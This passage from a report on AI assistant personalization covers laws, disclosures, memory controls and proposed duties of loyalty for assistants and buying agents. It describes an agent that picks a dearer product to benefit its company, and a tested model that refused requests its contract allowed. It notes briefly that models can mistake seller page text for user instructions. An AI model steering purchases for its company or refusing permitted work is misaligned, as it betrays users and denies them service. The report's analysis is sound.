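| GDPR (EU) | Purposes, recipients, a copy of the data; the logic of significant automated decisions | Correct or erase data; refuse marketing; object to some other profiling | Stored profile; written guesses; unwritten ones unclear |
| Digital Markets Act (EU) | What the largest platforms want consent for | Refuse to let them combine data across services | Stored profile |
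| AI Act (EU) | That users are dealing with AI; the model's objective, to regulators only | Nothing | Objective, but out of users' sight |
| Consumer law (EU) | Main ranking criteria in many product searches; paid placement | Nothing | Part of the objective, when shopping |
| Digital Fairness Act (EU, proposed) | Information about agents that make contracts | Addictive features; a buying agent's parameters and autonomy | Part of the objective |
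| FTC Act (US) | Nothing in general, but claims must not deceive | Nothing | Stated objective, if specific enough to be false |
| Privacy law and automated decision rules (California) | Data held, including inferences; from 2027, the logic of significant decisions | Correct or delete data; opt out of sale and some automated decisions | Stored profile; written guesses; unwritten ones unclear |
| Companion chatbot law (California) | That it is AI, where users could be misled; break reminders for minors | Nothing | None of the three |
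| Pricing law (New York) | That an algorithm used personal data to set the price | Nothing | Use of a profile in prices only |
| Recommendation rules (China) | Basic principles, purpose and main workings | Turn off personal targeting; delete tags | Stated objective; stored profile |

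## Which disclosures, controls and duties have been proposed?

Most existing laws let AI companies decide how to explain their assistants and which settings to offer. Researchers and campaigners have proposed specific notices and controls, mostly to help users look after their own interests. Several legal scholars think this asks too much of users. They want companies to have a duty to act in users' interests, whether or not anyone reads a notice or changes a setting.

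### Where to put the explanation

Users are most likely to notice a short statement inside the app. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Six found it easier to mention a disability to an assistant than to a person, mainly because they didn't expect the assistant to judge them. Three others thought more about the company that stores the conversation, and told the assistant less. Taheri and colleagues conclude that the chat should show who can see a conversation, how long the company keeps it and whether the company trains on it, because the chat is where people decide what to say.

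Taheri and colleagues also propose a brief note giving the reason for each personalized answer, with a quick way to reply "not here" or "not anymore". They present it as an idea to test, since only one participant wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark had prompted a suggestion and why. ChatGPT's Sources list shows which chats contributed to an answer, but users still have to work out what each one changed.

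A standard label would help people choose an assistant. It could show, in the same order for every product, whether the assistant shows ads, whether the company earns commissions and whether memory is on by default. Journalists and researchers could check the label against a full public document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which can include exceptions that don't fit on the label.

### Profiles that people can inspect and correct

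The idea of a readable profile page dates back to at least the 1990s, when Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, worked on programs that adapt to their users. Kay argued that people should be able to inspect and correct a program's model of them, and called a model that allows this "scrutable". Kay's um toolkit, published in 1995, stored the evidence about each attribute of the user and the source of each piece. It drew a conclusion only when one was needed, so a user who disagreed could look at the evidence and add to it.

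With this method, the mattress buyer's profile would contain more than the words "tight budget". It might list:

- April: the user said money was tight.
- July: a receipt in the connected mailbox showed an expensive holiday.
- Today: the user called a $2,000 mattress tempting.

The assistant could then ask whether the budget still applies. If the buyer replied that the holiday was a gift, the assistant would add that reply to the list and give it more weight than the receipt.

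Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) recommend giving AI companions memory that users can inspect and revise. In their study, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, 19 people used an AI companion for 14 days. Its memory of earlier experiences helped it personalize its support, but it sometimes forgot users' corrections.

Kay's approach works best for memories that are saved separately. ChatGPT's merged summaries would be harder to trace to their evidence, and the inferred profile has no list of evidence.

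### Keeping a detail in its context

Seven of the 12 people in the disability study were glad that an assistant could remember things they would otherwise have to keep repeating. But the assistant also brought up these details in the wrong contexts. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested an evening glass of water, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap. When the same participant wanted somewhere to have dinner with a friend, the assistant objected that the meal didn't fit their diet.

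Deleting stored facts would have been a poor solution for one participant, because they were correct and useful elsewhere. The participant already kept separate accounts for business and personal use. Taheri and colleagues suggest that an assistant should record the context in which the user disclosed each fact, and use the fact only in that context unless the user allows wider use. If a user mentioned a bad back in a chat about painkillers, the assistant would then not use that fact when planning a holiday. It might also not use it in a chat about mattresses, where the user would probably want it to.

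A "remember this" control on each message has a similar problem. Four of the eight participants who discussed one didn't want it. One said they couldn't define in advance when a fact would be relevant. The buyer who mentioned a bad back last spring, for example, didn't know that a mattress would come up later.

Expiry dates suit facts that become outdated better. One participant liked the idea of telling the assistant to forget details once a project was over, with a limit of a year. This would work for information about a tight budget, but not for information about a chronic illness.

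Most of these were reactions to ideas the interviewer raised, and the participants were unusually experienced with technology. But anyone can copy their habit of stating a need instead of a diagnosis. The buyer could ask for a firm mattress that is easy to get out of, without mentioning their back.

A user could also take their profile to another service. EU law often lets people move data they have provided to a company, but regulators don't think this right covers the company's own conclusions. The buyer could take the original remark about money, but perhaps not ChatGPT's summary of it. The remark would be more useful to a new assistant because a summary could pass on old mistakes. But two companies would then hold the data unless the buyer deleted the first copy.

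### Deciding in advance what to forget

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose that people choose once which subjects an assistant should keep out of its memory. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten, and sorted them into 15 categories. These include health and finances, which are familiar from privacy law, and negative self-image and emotional vulnerability, which are less so. The researchers point out that someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are secretly looking for another job.

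Their system, FENCE, protects all 15 categories unless the user deselects some. A small language model checks each message. If it finds a protected subject, the assistant can still use the information in the current conversation, but FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours unless the user chooses otherwise. This also protects people who reveal something halfway through a chat, when it is too late to start a temporary one.

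Fifteen people tried both FENCE and an ordinary memory page. With the ordinary page, three found the memory settings without help, and seven asked the chatbot to forget. Twelve found FENCE's handling of memory easier to understand, but FENCE didn't significantly reduce their mental effort. In a separate test on 1,300 messages, FENCE's model missed about 18% of the categories that researchers had identified, and about 32% of the categories it flagged were wrong.

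The mattress buyer's bad back is health information and their tight budget is financial information, so FENCE would by default delete both, along with any useful comparison of mattresses in the same chat. The buyer could relax this protection, but only before the conversation was deleted.

### Choosing the goal itself

*Safe by Default*, from the campaign coalition People vs Big Tech, proposes letting social media users set what their feeds optimize for, with sliders for things like local or global relevance. An assistant could similarly let users choose between bluntness and comfort.

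Users change settings after an assistant has been trained, so in most cases a bluntness setting would just add an instruction on top of the habits the assistant learned in training. The company would need to test whether the setting makes the assistant point out more real problems or only sound ruder.

### Duties of loyalty

Even the best of these designs requires the user to read, choose or check something. On the blog Balkinization (2014), Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed putting more of the responsibility on companies by making some online services "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first. A company with this duty could not use people's data against their interests, even if it had never promised not to.

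In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that notice and choice can't prevent manipulation when hardly anyone reads the notice and the company can shape the choice. Under their proposal, a company would owe people a duty of loyalty if it invited their trust, if it controlled their data and what they saw online, and if they exposed their vulnerabilities to it. A company whose assistant invites users to connect their email and health records seems to qualify.

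A duty of data loyalty would bar a company from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with users' best interests. Critics object that this duty is vague. In reply, *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) proposes adding specific rules for five contexts, including personalization.

The best-known critique of the information fiduciary idea comes from Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen. In *Symposium*, they summarize their case, using Facebook as the main example. They argue that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. While only advertisers pay, the company has little reason to put users first. They add that Facebook, unlike a doctor, doesn't need much personal data to provide its service, which is a communications network. The full article,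 *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019), warns that the idea could make people complacent about the power of dominant platforms.

The comparison with doctors is fairer for AI assistants than for Facebook, because an assistant gives individual advice and may need health information, such as that a user has a bad back, to do it well. Duties to shareholders needn't prevent companies from also having duties to users. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that healthcare and finance companies already balance duties to shareholders against duties to patients and clients.

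Khan and Pozen's point about advertising is harder to answer for ChatGPT's free plan. A duty strict enough to stop OpenAI from profiting from a user's weak moments would probably make its ads less valuable, so the company would have reason to interpret the duty narrowly. A duty of loyalty also would not create competitors for dissatisfied users to switch to.

### Loyalty when an assistant can buy things

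The case for a duty of loyalty is stronger when an assistant acts as an agent and spends the user's money. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes an agent that finds an item at $450 and at $425, and buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with the seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure is inadequate here because users may not see the options that the agent rejected. They want developers, and the companies that offer agents to the public, to have four obligations:

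1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
2. Don't steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
3. Use data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Ask before taking certain high-stakes actions.

They would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, so a mattress purchase would not be covered at first. A more serious weakness is that the third obligation would let a company use the data for advertising if the user agreed, and people agree to almost anything to get past a consent screen.

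The AI AGENT Act, a bill by US Senator Mark Warner, would close that gap. Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it is before a Senate committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It covers agents that people authorize to act for them on large online platforms. The bill would bar these agents from using people's data for advertising or benefiting themselves at users' expense, and users could not waive the protections.

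The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), the draft published in June, would require agents to record their actions and show users the record on request. In the $450 example, the record would include the purchase, but the draft doesn't require it to include the $425 offer. It would also count AI services with more than 50 million US customers as large platforms and let people delegate control of their account settings. A user could apparently appoint an outside agent to manage ChatGPT's memory settings, which would help people who never open them.

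Companies could also accept such duties voluntarily. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reviewed the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted these duties, even for paying subscribers. But companies that sell software to lawyers often accept limited versions, because lawyers need them to keep clients' information privileged. Greenwood suggests writing loyalty into contracts as specific behaviour that outsiders can test, such as disclosing any seller's payment that influences a recommendation.

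A small OpenAI model working under such a contract passed 33 of Greenwood's 40 consumer tests. But only two of the tests checked whether payment from a seller affected the result, so the score is weak evidence of how the model handles conflicts of interest. In the failures Greenwood highlights, the model refused requests that the contract allowed.

### Safer defaults and expert readers

People vs Big Tech wants large social media platforms to turn behavioural profiling off by default and recommend posts using only what people have deliberately told them. An assistant could follow the same principle by saving a memory only when the user asks. This would protect people who never open the settings, but it would inconvenience those who rely on memory most, whom Taheri and colleagues warn designers not to overlook. Two of their participants type slowly, so repeating their needs in every chat takes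 real effort.

Expert auditors could read the long documents and test the products on everyone's behalf. Warner's draft would let the FTC recognize independent bodies to certify agents, and a certified agent would be presumed to comply unless someone showed otherwise. No certifier could get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform, but it could still get all of it from the industry as a whole. A lenient certifier would then be giving its clients legal protection. A consumer organisation with other income would be more independent. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing group, held a meeting on how to create market pressure for loyal agents, which it describes in *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*.

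### Trade secrets, marketers and overload

Most of the proposed notices would not expose trade secrets, though companies may object that the proposals would. A buyer's saved budget is their own information, and a shop can admit that it told the assistant to favour its own mattresses without revealing how the model works. Training weights and exact ranking formulas are more sensitive, but an auditor could examine them in confidence.

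The risk of manipulation by marketers is more serious. If a company announced that its assistant favours mattresses with many five-star reviews, some sellers would buy reviews. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that sellers may write their pages to influence agents, and that models sometimes mistake text on a page for the user's instructions. Loyal agents could make this worse, since sellers who can't reach people through ads will try harder to influence the software. A company can limit the damage by disclosing its broad criteria and which of the user's details it used, while keeping its methods for detecting fake reviews private.

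The hardest objection to answer is that disclosures and controls would overload users. One participant in the disability study thought that controls over what passes between chats would "probably be overwhelming", but also wanted a way to make the assistant forget personal health symptoms. A company could explain an answer only when a saved detail changes it, and rely on defaults for the rest. Duties and audits avoid the problem almost entirely, since they don't require the user to do anything.

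### Four hard cases

Richards and Hartzog distinguish between loyalty as obedience, which lawyers owe their clients, and loyalty as acting in someone's best interests. They prefer the second for most digital consumers, so an assistant might have to refuse a user who tells it to praise all their business ideas. But refusing can be insensitive. One participant in the disability study, who has an anxiety disorder, asked ChatGPT what jobs would suit their needs, and it advised them to get better at handling feedback.

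Taheri and colleagues would treat the style of feedback as an access need, like text that works with a screen reader. A company could let users choose how gently the assistant delivers criticism, but it would not let a saved setting stop the assistant from telling them that a plan loses money on every sale. Someone who wants only praise for a birthday toast can still ask for it in that chat.

One participant used a sibling's paid ChatGPT account. If the sibling asked about mattresses, a note reading "because of your bad back" would reveal the participant's health problem, and the recommendation might not suit the sibling. Separate profiles under one account would solve both problems if people remembered to switch. The note could also say only "I used a saved detail" until someone entered a passcode.

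Richards and Hartzog give the example of a trustee who refuses to spend a teenage orphan's money on sports cars. A company with a similar duty could refuse to let a 14-year-old turn on personalized ads or constant flattery. It is less obvious who should see the teenager's profile page. A parent might spot a dangerous misunderstanding there, or discover that their child had asked about being gay. Parents could control some of the switches without seeing the page's contents. The company would first have to know the user's age, and guessing it would add another inference to the profile. The studies of disability and forgetting included only adults, so they offer little guidance on teenagers.

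OpenAI may still use limited context in rare, high-risk situations when a user has turned memory off. A duty to act in users' best interests would support this if it helped someone in danger. Warner's draft is harder to apply because it forbids agents both to cause foreseeable harm and to use data beyond what the delegated task reasonably requires. FENCE wouldn't settle the matter, because it covers only the memory that users encounter, not the company's internal uses. It would be more honest to label the switch "Stop personalizing" and state the exception beside it. An auditor could then check that the company doesn't use the retained context for anything else.

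### What the mattress buyer would see

In *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, Greenwood imagines a man who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent would put his interests first, while search results might be full of sponsored products. The table applies each proposal to the mattress question. All the wording is invented, and the label and the last four rows describe an imaginary assistant, not ChatGPT.

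| Approach | What the buyer would read | What the buyer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in the app | "We want to help you finish what you came for. We also track how often you come back, and we show ads on this plan." | Open the details |
| Reason on the answer | "I kept to mattresses under $500 because you said in April that money was tight. Without that, I would have suggested a $900 one." | "Not here" or "Not anymore" |
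| Profile page | "Tight budget. Source: your chat on April 14. Used in three answers." | Correct it, or delete it along with the original remark |
| Standard label | "Ads: yes. Commission on sales: 3%. Memory: on by default. Contract puts your interests first: no." | Compare it with another assistant |
| Full public document | "The assistant must not recommend a dearer product because a seller pays us." | Report an answer that breaks the rule |
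| Separate contexts | "Use your bad back in: health chats only." | Add shopping |
| Expiry date | "I'll forget your budget on December 31." | Change the date or keep it |
| Answer without personalization | "This answer uses only what you typed today." | Choose "Just this once" or "Always" |
| Export | "Your file contains 32 details, with dates and sources." | Download it, leave items out, or delete the originals |
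| Choice of goal | "Before I spend over $500: give me the drawbacks first." | Switch to "Keep it gentle" |
| Duty of loyalty | "We recommend what best fits your request, and we take no payment that depends on your choice." | See the rejected options; complain to a regulator |
| Protective default | "I haven't saved what you said about your back." | "Remember it" |
| Expert audit | "Independent testers asked 400 shopping questions last month and found no sign that payments changed the answers." | Read the report |
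| Shop's own app | "This shop has told me to recommend only its own mattresses." | Check another shop |

Some of these lines would be easy to add, but others would require a business to change how it operates. For example, the shop could truthfully display the loyalty line only if it stopped telling its assistant to favour the shop's own mattresses.
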